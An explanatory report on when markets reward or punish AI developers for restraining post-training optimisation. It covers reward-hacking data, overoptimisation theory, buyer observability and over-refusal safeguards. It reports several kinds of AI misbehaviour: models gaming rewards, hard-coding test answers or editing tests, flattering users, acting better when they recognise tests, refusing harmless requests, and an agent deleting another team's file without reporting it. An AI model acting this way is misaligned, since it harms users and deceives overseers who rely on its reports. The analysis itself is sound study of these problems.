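# When markets reward AI developers for conservative optimisation and when they punish it

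## What conservative optimisation is and what it costs a developer

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In the second, called post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves towards users. The developer chooses measures, such as whether users liked an answer, whether code passed its tests or how long users stayed, and adjusts the model until its scores go up. How far to push those scores is both a commercial and a technical decision. Post-training is also a growing part of the business. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training.

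Conservative optimisation is restraint in that decision, though the phrase has no settled definition. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it for limits on how hard a finished system searches for high-scoring actions while it runs, and expects those limits to reduce performance considerably. Theorists also use the term "conservative strategies", as in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), for training methods that allow for errors in the scores a model learns from. A related idea is the quantilizer, which picks at random among the better options instead of taking the best one. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) favour designs of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.

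In this report, conservative optimisation means training or releasing a model with less optimisation pressure than would maximise a measured target, in order to preserve safety properties that the target does not capture. Aggressive optimisation means pushing further towards the target and accepting more risk to those properties. The target is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure, as when a thumbs-up is used to measure benefit to the user. The definition depends on the developer's purpose, so a developer who stops training because the computing budget ran out has not optimised conservatively, even if the resulting model is identical to one that was optimised conservatively.

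### From example answers to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was then updating ChatGPT. Engineers took a pre-trained model and trained it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered a prompt, a set of reward signals scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

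A reward signal can be a simple rule, such as a program that checks whether code passes its tests. It can also come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. OpenAI's signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users liked the answer. Each signal has a weight, and the weights largely determine what kind of model training produces.

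The developer then tests the candidate. In offline evaluations, it answers fixed sets of questions, with no live users. Experts also chat with it, and safety tests can block a launch. If these go well, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with everybody else's before deciding whether to launch.

A developer can hold back along this path by giving user approval less weight, penalising drift from an earlier model, stopping sooner, or not releasing the result.

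The best public record of a developer choosing how much weight to give a reward comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on that prediction, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

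| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received, against baseline | Helpfulness score, against baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give hearts at the close of a friendly conversation, which explains the last column. The model learned to close conversations, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's test without doing the task as intended. Han and colleagues saw the repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version's safety score slipped about as much.

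By choosing the moderate version, Meta would give up roughly 18 percentage points of the gain in hearts. The experiment measures this loss of user approval quite precisely, but it gives little indication of the effect on profit. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who already like a product will both click hearts and come back whatever the model does, so this correlation doesn't show that winning more hearts would retain more users. Users also gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the aggressive version's 28% gain is a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. Both heart-seeking versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which seems undesirable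 in a chatbot that depends on conversation.

Early stopping also has a documented case. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards from preference models only in the last 400, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. It limited these rewards even though they were useful. Over that final stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's, rose from 62.1 to 87.6.

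In April 2025, OpenAI considered withholding an update to its GPT-4o model after some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it launched the update because trial users liked it.

### The standard objective

The penalty for drift has a standard mathematical form. In training, the developer looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

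Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. π is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and π₀ is the reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The reward r(x, y) is the score for giving answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and π's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over π's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more.

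The remaining parameter, β, sets how heavily drift is penalised. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a large β penalises drift strongly and a small one permits more aggressive optimisation. At β = 0 only the reward counts, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nothing then ties the model to what it was before.

The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, and one of them flatters the user and scores one point higher. With the same reward and the same knowledge, the trained model flatters 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 0.2.

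Developers differ a lot in how strongly they penalise divergence from the reference model, and the penalty coefficient β alone does not show how cautious a developer is. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek's first stage of reinforcement learning set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty was not measured against a fixed model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that some successful recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty altogether. A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. If the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, the proxy score can become extremely high while the divergence stays small, a failure that *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses under the name "catastrophic Goodhart". *Gradient Regularization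 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a lower β with periodic resets of the reference model and found that the two gave similar scores on the reward model, but the resets gave markedly higher true reward.

### Why more pressure can lower quality

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a stark version of this, in which an optimiser with limited resources takes them away from anything the proxy leaves out. If the process settles at all, the omitted things end up at their minimum. Safety properties that nobody scores are among the things a proxy leaves out.

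Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model. The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers from a language model and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. A larger n means more optimisation pressure.

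Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the original model and the optimised one, they found that the gold score followed the curve

d(α − βd)

where α is how fast true quality rises at the start and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. (This β is a constant that fits the curve to the data, not the penalty weight of the previous formula.) Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1. Quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5, falls to 1.6 at d = 8, and is back to zero at d = 10, where the model is no better than before anyone optimised it. The proxy score keeps rising the whole way. A developer who watches only that score sees steady progress from 5 to 10.

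These values exaggerate the range. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion candidate answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 candidates, or a d of about 3.2, and found that the formula they had fitted on data up to 1,000 candidates still held.

The curve bends for two reasons. First, part of any high score is luck, so picking the highest scores partly picks noise. Under the simple assumptions Gao and colleagues make about the noise, this alone would only slow the gains. They attribute the actual downturn mostly to the second reason, which is that the model starts producing outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

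The paper is now dated, since its models belong to the GPT-3 family from 2020. It also used a network in place of humans, so it could not capture the further gap between what people click and what is good for them. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better quality for a given amount of drift, though according to the paper this might depend on its experimental settings.

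The basic pattern has held up well in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived how far a developer should optimise given the data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Pushing K far beyond log M risks over-optimising against the proxy. Adding data raises the square root of log M only slowly. It rose by a factor of 1.4 across the paper's experiments, while the number of comparisons rose by a factor of 500, from 600 to 300,000. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van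 Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes ends in catastrophe, while constraining its capabilities by the right amount yields valuable results.

Whether extra optimisation pressure does harm depends on the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which the user holds a mistaken belief. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the mistake. On those prompts, best-of-n selection made the model more sycophantic as n grew, while on the rest it made the model less sycophantic. A cautious developer therefore has no reason to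 limit optimisation where the reward tracks the truth.

A developer who stops short of the peak of the curve gives up real quality, which customers may notice and pay for. Stopping at the peak gives up only a higher score, but this can still lose sales because buyers and investors often see the score and not the quality. A safety property can also start to deteriorate well before overall quality does, and then keeping it means stopping while further training would still please customers.

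### Neighbouring things

Spending on safety research is a different kind of cost from restraining optimisation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) treats safety as something a firm buys, in the form of extra data and training, and assumes that more of it never makes the model less useful. A developer who restrains optimisation may spend nothing extra but forgoes sales. Spending can also reduce the need for restraint. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, so a developer who spends money on a better proxy can optimise further before results get worse.

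Usage rules, such as a ban on using a chatbot for fraud, restrict customers without changing the model's answers, so they are not conservative optimisation either. A conservatively optimised model can still be strong. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong model whose developer used one particular reward sparingly, while a small, cheap model trained hard on thumbs-up ratings is weak but aggressively optimised. Meta's three versions make a clean comparison because they share a base model and differ in only one weight.

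### Harm to users and harm to strangers

Whether a safety property protects customers or other people makes a large commercial difference. When a model confirms a user's wrong idea about a medicine, or reports that code works when it does not, the harm falls on the user. Third-party harm falls on people who neither bought nor used the product, and the buyer may be entirely satisfied. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most of what they list under malicious use is third-party harm, such as scams, blackmail, intimate images made without consent and cyberattacks.

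A malfunction can harm users, other people, or both. OpenAI wrote that its April 2025 update could fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, and a user's anger may well be directed at someone who has never opened the app. Users who realise what happened can at least complain, cancel or warn others, but a non-user has no subscription to cancel.

### When restraint pays

The following condition is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a result from the literature. Restraint pays when

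g < dR + L

Here g is the extra profit from choosing the aggressive option over the conservative one, and d is the chance that people notice the harm and trace it to the developer, not the distance d used above. R is the future profit the developer then loses as customers leave or trust it less. L is the expected legal cost from fines, damages and settlements. It already includes the chance of having to pay them, so it isn't multiplied by d. The economics of reputation explains how large R can be, and liability law explains how large L can be. Where buyers prefer the careful behaviour, g is negative, and restraint is more profitable even if nobody would ever find out about the harm.

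A hypothetical company is choosing between two versions of an assistant. The aggressive version keeps more people subscribed and brings in an extra $10 million. If its harm were discovered and traced to the company, the company would lose $60 million in future profit. The company puts the chance of that at 10% and its expected legal cost at $1.5 million. Its expected loss, dR + L, is therefore $6 million + $1.5 million = $7.5 million, so the aggressive version is more profitable. If better outside testing raised the chance of detection to 20%, the expected loss would be $13.5 million and the conservative version would be more profitable. The two are equally profitable when the chance is about 14%.

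If the victims are strangers, customers care less, so R might be only $20 million. Even with a 20% chance of detection, the company expects to lose only $4 million in future business, and restraint is profitable only if the expected legal cost exceeds $6 million.

The condition covers only profit, so it leaves out any harm that nobody notices and no court charges for, however bad it is. It also treats the four quantities as known, but in practice a developer has to guess at all of them. Han and colleagues came close to measuring g, but in hearts rather than dollars.

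## Which safety properties of a model buyers can observe

Restraint is more often profitable when people are likely to notice the harm it prevents and trace it to the developer. They are almost certain to do so for some faults but very unlikely to for others, even serious ones. Economists classify a product's qualities by when, if ever, a buyer can judge them, and the same classification works for a language model's behaviour.

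A buyer can judge a search attribute before paying, but an experience attribute only by using the product. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974), which restates this distinction from a 1970 paper, gives the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second. The tuna buyer's main power over the canner is to not buy the brand again. Advertising helps the buyer little, since the makers of a stomach remedy would call it the most soothing on the market even if it were the least. An AI developer has the same incentive to call its model the safest, whether or not it is.

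Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence attributes, which a buyer cannot reliably judge even after use. The usual example is a car repair. The customer can tell afterwards that the repair solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). Some economists also use the term for how a product is made. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the example of tuna, since buyers cannot tell by eating it whether the fishing methods were dolphin-friendly.

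According to *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), users of an AI service can usually observe its price, interface and speed, but often cannot fully judge its reliability or the consequences of its errors, even after using it. In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (2022), Biermann, Horton and Walter gave 1,263 people an estimation task with advice from an algorithm, and found that the participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. The study covered one narrow task, and people may be better at judging a chatbot they use every day.

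### Why hidden quality can drive out careful sellers

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what can happen when only sellers know how good their products are. The example was used cars, and a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The argument runs as follows:

1. Cars differ in quality, and buyers would pay more for a good one.
2. Owners know how good their cars are, and buyers do not.
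3. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, all cars sell at the same price, and buyers will pay no more than the average car on offer is worth to them.
4. Owners will not sell a car for less than it is worth to them.
5. The best cars therefore leave the market, which lowers the average, so buyers offer less and the next-best cars leave too.

In Akerlof's model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both sides could gain from the sale of any car. But at a price p of up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality below p, which have an average quality of p/2. Those cars are worth an average of 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to buyers, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so there is no price at which cars sell.

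The collapse need not be total. Suppose that equal numbers of three kinds of developer sell coding assistants, with these invented figures per customer:

| Developer | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $120 | $100 |
| Middling | $90 | $80 |
| Careless | $60 | $50 |

The cost includes any revenue the developer gives up through restraint. If buyers could tell the assistants apart, all three kinds of developer could sell at a profit, and the careful ones would create the most value. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $90. Careful developers would lose at least $10 on every customer, so they leave. The average then drops to $75, which is below the middling developers' costs, so they leave too and only the careless developers remain.

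The result depends on the figures. If care cost $85 instead of $100, everybody could stay in the market at a price of $90. Buyers in the example also never learn anything, whereas Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as ways real markets cope. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experimental version of the market with AI systems in place of cars.

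### Hidden traits and hidden effort

AI developers decide how their models turn out, whereas used-car dealers mostly sell cars as they find them. Economists call it adverse selection when buyers cannot see what a seller or product is like, and moral hazard when they cannot see what the seller does. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) illustrates both with a restaurant. Diners face adverse selection if they can't see how talented the chef is, and moral hazard if they can't see whether the chef bought fresh ingredients or cheap ones.

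Moral hazard describes a developer choosing how hard to train a model better than adverse selection does. Like the chef buying ingredients, the developer makes the choice again for every version and can change it without telling anyone. Adverse selection also applies, because developers differ in skill and in how much they care about safety, and Bar-Isaac and Tadelis consider such mixed cases more realistic. A customer looking at a finished model is also much like Akerlof's car buyer, since the training is over and the customer can only guess at the result.

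A good record is weaker evidence of future quality when that quality depends on a repeated choice rather than a lasting ability. A chef's talent lasts, so one good meal is evidence about the next, but the chef will keep buying fresh ingredients only while doing so is profitable. Similarly, a customer who was happy with a developer's last model has less reason to trust the next one than the record suggests, because the developer may stop optimising conservatively if it is no longer profitable.

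When buyers get better information, bad sellers should leave the market under adverse selection and improve under moral hazard. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) compares the two effects on eBay. Until May 2008, sellers there could punish a buyer's negative rating with one of their own, which made buyers afraid to complain. Then eBay allowed sellers to leave only positive ratings. The study followed about 15,000 sellers before and after the change. Buyers became more satisfied, as measured by a separate anonymous rating that eBay had not changed, but sellers did not leave any faster, so the gain came mostly from sellers improving.

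This is encouraging for AI, where better information might make existing developers more careful. But eBay sellers could improve with little effort, for example by describing items accurately and posting them on time. Restraint in training may require far greater sacrifices from a developer.

### Five behaviours

The table sorts five kinds of model behaviour by what buyers can see. A business that runs its own tests can see more than an individual user can, though not always much more.

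| Behaviour | For an individual user | For a business that tests |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | Experience, close to search | Search |
| Cheating in code | Experience for programmers, credence for others | Experience, if it pays for checking |
| Flattery | Credence | Search, if it tests with known errors |
| Rare dangerous behaviour | Credence | Mostly credence |
| Restraint that leaves no trace in ordinary use | Credence | Credence |

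Needless refusal, or over-refusal, is the easiest safety property for buyers to observe. Users know what they asked for and can see that the model declined. A free trial lets them observe this before paying, which makes it almost a search attribute. The exception is an answer that leaves out the useful part without indicating the omission, because users who don't know something is missing won't complain.

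A model can cheat in code by writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect without doing the calculation. The user sees that the tests pass. A programmer who reads the code may catch this at once, or may discover it when the program fails a month later. A user who cannot program may never find out why their figures are wrong. Expertise makes the same kind of difference in other markets. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of research on credence goods, notes that customers who can make the diagnosis themselves may have no credence problem. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

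Users can read every word of a model's flattery, but they lack the independent knowledge to recognise that the praise is undeserved or the agreement mistaken. In one respect this is worse than Akerlof's market, where buyers know they can't judge quality and so offer less. Users who like flattery and mistake it for good judgement may pay more for the worse product. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis describe a similar problem with experts whose clients can't tell, even afterwards, whether the outcome was good. These experts are tempted to satisfy their clients' expectations whether or not those expectations are right.

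Individual users are unlikely to see a model's rare dangerous behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a user who has 1,000 conversations with it has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. A developer whose users have ten million conversations a day would have about 100 cases a day to find. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for such behaviour before release, in which the developer removes identifying details from real conversations with earlier models, has the new model write the next reply, and audits the results. Buyers rarely have a comparable store of conversations.

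The harm may also affect a stranger, and the user may not hear of it even if their own conversation caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Buyers may not be able to tell whether a developer showed restraint in training. Two developers might sell models that behave identically in ordinary use, even though one stopped training early to keep its model safe in rare situations. Customers have reason to care, since such a situation may arise, but they can't tell the models apart through daily use. They would need to see the training records or trust someone who had seen them.

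### Faults that short tests miss

Buyers could observe some faults but don't usually test for long enough to see them. A model might behave well for fifty messages and then gradually start to encourage a user's delusion. Somebody who tries a few short questions before subscribing will see nothing wrong. Heavy users will encounter the fault, which makes it an experience attribute for them, but each reply may differ so little from the last that they don't notice the change. A user whom the model has gradually persuaded is also a poor judge of whether it went wrong.

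Formal testing has a related weakness, in that a good score in one setting may not carry over to another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test. It also found that testing a model only through direct queries gives a misleading picture of its safety when customers will run it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. Neither finding is specifically about long conversations.

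A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is harder still to judge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some frontier systems have shown this ability in the past year. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that safety claims based on tests are incomplete unless the testers work out how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises one. A buyer who inspects such a model before purchase gets too favourable a result.

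### Businesses that test and switch

The theory may be too pessimistic about business customers. A company can run its own tests, keep contracts with several suppliers and move its work when one disappoints. Business customers should therefore be able to judge quality better than Akerlof assumed buyers could, and developers should have more to lose by neglecting it.

Experiments give this objection some support. Dulleck and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2007). In that experiment, the market worked better when sellers could build a reputation, and better still when they also had to compete.

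Their own experiment, on credence goods, was less encouraging. Some of its 936 participants played sellers who knew whether a customer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment. In some versions of the market, sellers could supply the cheap treatment to customers who needed the expensive one. Reputation made little difference in those versions. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still frequently supplied too little, even though customers could see from their earnings that the treatment had failed. A rule requiring sellers to supply sufficient quality helped far more. However, the customers knew only their own history with each seller, whereas real companies share their experiences of sellers with each other.

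The objection is right about needless refusals. A company can put a thousand of its own past requests to several models, count the refusals and choose accordingly. If an update makes the model worse, the company will soon know.

Companies can also detect cheating in code, but checking costs money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that people could check in seconds. They argue that checking becomes the scarce resource as models take on longer tasks, and that companies will find it rational to use unverified work. Having a second supplier's model review the code is cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that models can share blind spots, so the review can create false confidence. Even specialists miss some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute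 (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has several times revised a monitor it built to detect cheating, and still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

A company can test a model for flattery by giving it false statements and counting how many it corrects. But the company has to think of running the test, and the result depends on how the prompts are worded. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that the UK institute found a gap of 24 percentage points on its sycophancy scale between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A company that lets its staff try two assistants and buys the one they prefer may well choose the one that flatters them more. Switching suppliers on that basis makes the problem worse, because it rewards the developer that optimised hardest for users' approval.

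Buyers will struggle to observe dangerous behaviour that is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a company needs about 300,000 conversations, and a person or program must recognise the fault. That is feasible for a large bank but not for a dental practice. A company that divides its work among several suppliers gets less evidence about each. Testers need fewer trials if they deliberately provoke the behaviour, but they can only do this for dangers they have thought of. A company also has less reason to pay to look for faults if the likely victims are strangers.

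Buyers cannot detect a developer's restraint by testing models or switching between them if that restraint has no visible effect in ordinary use. A large customer could ask to see training records before signing a contract, but it would have to rely on what the developer chose to show.

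## Faults that buyers notice: needless refusals and cheating in code

Customers know when a chatbot has refused a harmless request, and programmers often find out when a coding assistant has faked a result. Both faults are experience attributes, which buyers can judge once they use a product, so a developer that ignores them should soon hear complaints. But the two complaints push the developer in opposite directions. Refusing less often can mean accepting more risk of misuse, so customers who dislike refusals put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Cheating in code comes from training a model hard to pass tests, and developers that train more cautiously have an advantage with customers who dislike cheating.

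### The cost of refusing too much

Models refuse harmless requests because harmless and dangerous requests can look alike. A person can easily tell that a programmer who asks how to kill a process only wants to stop a running program, but other cases are hard for anyone to judge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

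Complaints about needless refusals go back years. When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, less than four months after Claude 2.1, it conceded that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily. It said the new ones were significantly less likely to refuse requests near the limits of its rules.

A developer can reduce refusals by loosening the rules, but the model then answers more dangerous requests as well as more harmless ones. The developer can also train the model to tell the two apart, which need not make it less safe. OpenAI reported the second kind of improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which handled unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

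A model may refuse fewer harmless requests because it is better at telling them from harmful ones or because it is laxer about both. Customers who ask only harmless questions can't tell which, so they reward the developer either way. Finding out requires attacking the model to see whether it will help with something harmful, which ordinary customers never do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes such attacks. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

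Anthropic faced the problem again in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5. It judged the model capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks and dangerous biology, so it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and stop Fable from answering. An older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user can see the switch. Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately made the classifiers stricter than ideal and that this would frustrate some users. The classifiers blocked Fable from answering in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

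That average doesn't show how unevenly the safeguards affected users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have run into the safeguards constantly, while a novelist might never have seen them. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The cautious choice therefore also had a commercial advantage, because blocking biology broadly let Anthropic sell the model sooner to everyone else.

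When dangerous requests are rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from somebody planning harm, and a classifier catches it but also blocks 5% of the harmless requests. The developer blocks about 5,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The people who sent the harmless requests know they got a worse answer, but nobody sees an attack that was prevented. Most of the victims of such an attack would have had no connection to the company.

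Two months after the launch, Anthropic released an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. In the example above, a cut of that size would leave 750 false alarms. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so the update did little for professional biologists.

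Needless refusals can become a problem again with each stronger model. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Its safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

Anthropic also tried safeguards that users couldn't see. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, it first used them in some cases of suspected distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Developers objected that they couldn't tell when this was happening. Anthropic said it had made the wrong tradeoff and moved to visible fallbacks. Hidden safeguards would have spared the company some complaints about individual answers, but customers would have had to trust Anthropic not to apply them needlessly.

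### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under a second name, Claude Mythos, with some of the safeguards lifted. At first, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers had access to Mythos 5. By the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos.

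The split works because the customers who lose most from strict safeguards are often the easiest to vet. A hospital's security team needs detailed answers about software vulnerabilities, and it can prove who it is. A member of the public usually can't, but is also much less likely to need those answers. Anthropic can therefore keep strict safeguards on the public version and lose fewer sales. In June 2026 both versions cost the same, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The equal price matters for safety because, if paying more removed the safeguards, anyone with enough money could get past them.

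The hypothetical company from earlier gains $10 million from the aggressive option, which here means selling one version with weak safeguards, and expects to lose $7.5 million from the harm this causes. Suppose $8 million of that gain would come from security and biology firms. If the company sells the public a strict version and spends $1 million on vetting to win back $6 million of the professional business, caution costs it $5 million instead of $10 million. That is less than the $7.5 million expected loss, so caution is now more profitable, provided the vetted customers cause no harm themselves.

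An independent researcher or a student may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them, so some needless refusals remain. The two versions also share risks, and weak safeguards on the public one cost Anthropic the sales of both for a while. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, recounts that somebody apparently got past Fable 5's guardrails shortly after its release, and that the US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, including the vetted ones, although it argued that the demonstration had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later restored both.

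Thompson also has some sympathy for cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. If they are right, caution itself brings in some revenue. Thompson still finds it plausible that the model's ability to find security flaws justified a careful release.

### How a coding model cheats

Suppose a programmer wants a function that calculates postage from a parcel's weight, and supplies three tests. A 1 kg parcel should cost $4, a 3 kg parcel $8 and a 10 kg parcel $22. The honest solution is to double the weight and add two. A cheating model writes a separate line for each tested weight that returns the expected price. All the tests pass, but a customer with a 5 kg parcel, who should pay $12, gets an error or a wrong price.

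Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat in code, because a reward for passing the tests doesn't depend on how the model passed them. If an honest attempt at a hard task works one time in ten and a cheat always works, cheating is ten times as likely to earn the reward. Unless the reward penalises cheating, training will push the model to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card, or safety report, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes returned the values that tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests to fit its code. It typically did so after several failed attempts at a proper solution, and Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking in training. When the company launched Claude 4 three months later, it said the new models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts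 or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. The figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often the new models still cheated.

Programmers discover the cheating because real use tests the code on cases the model has never seen. A business that posts parcels of every weight, for example, will hit the missing cases on the first day. Programmers take longer to notice when the faked code handles something rare, such as a leap year, or produces a statistic that nobody recalculates.

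When customers punish cheating in code, a developer can train its model less on the tests. It can also improve its checks by hiding some tests from the model, adding unusual cases or having a reviewer read the code. Customers reward less cheating however the developer achieves it, so the developer may improve its checks without reducing optimisation pressure.

### The Gray Swan tracker

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test for cheating by AI agents on ordinary tasks, only some of which involve coding. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It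 deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

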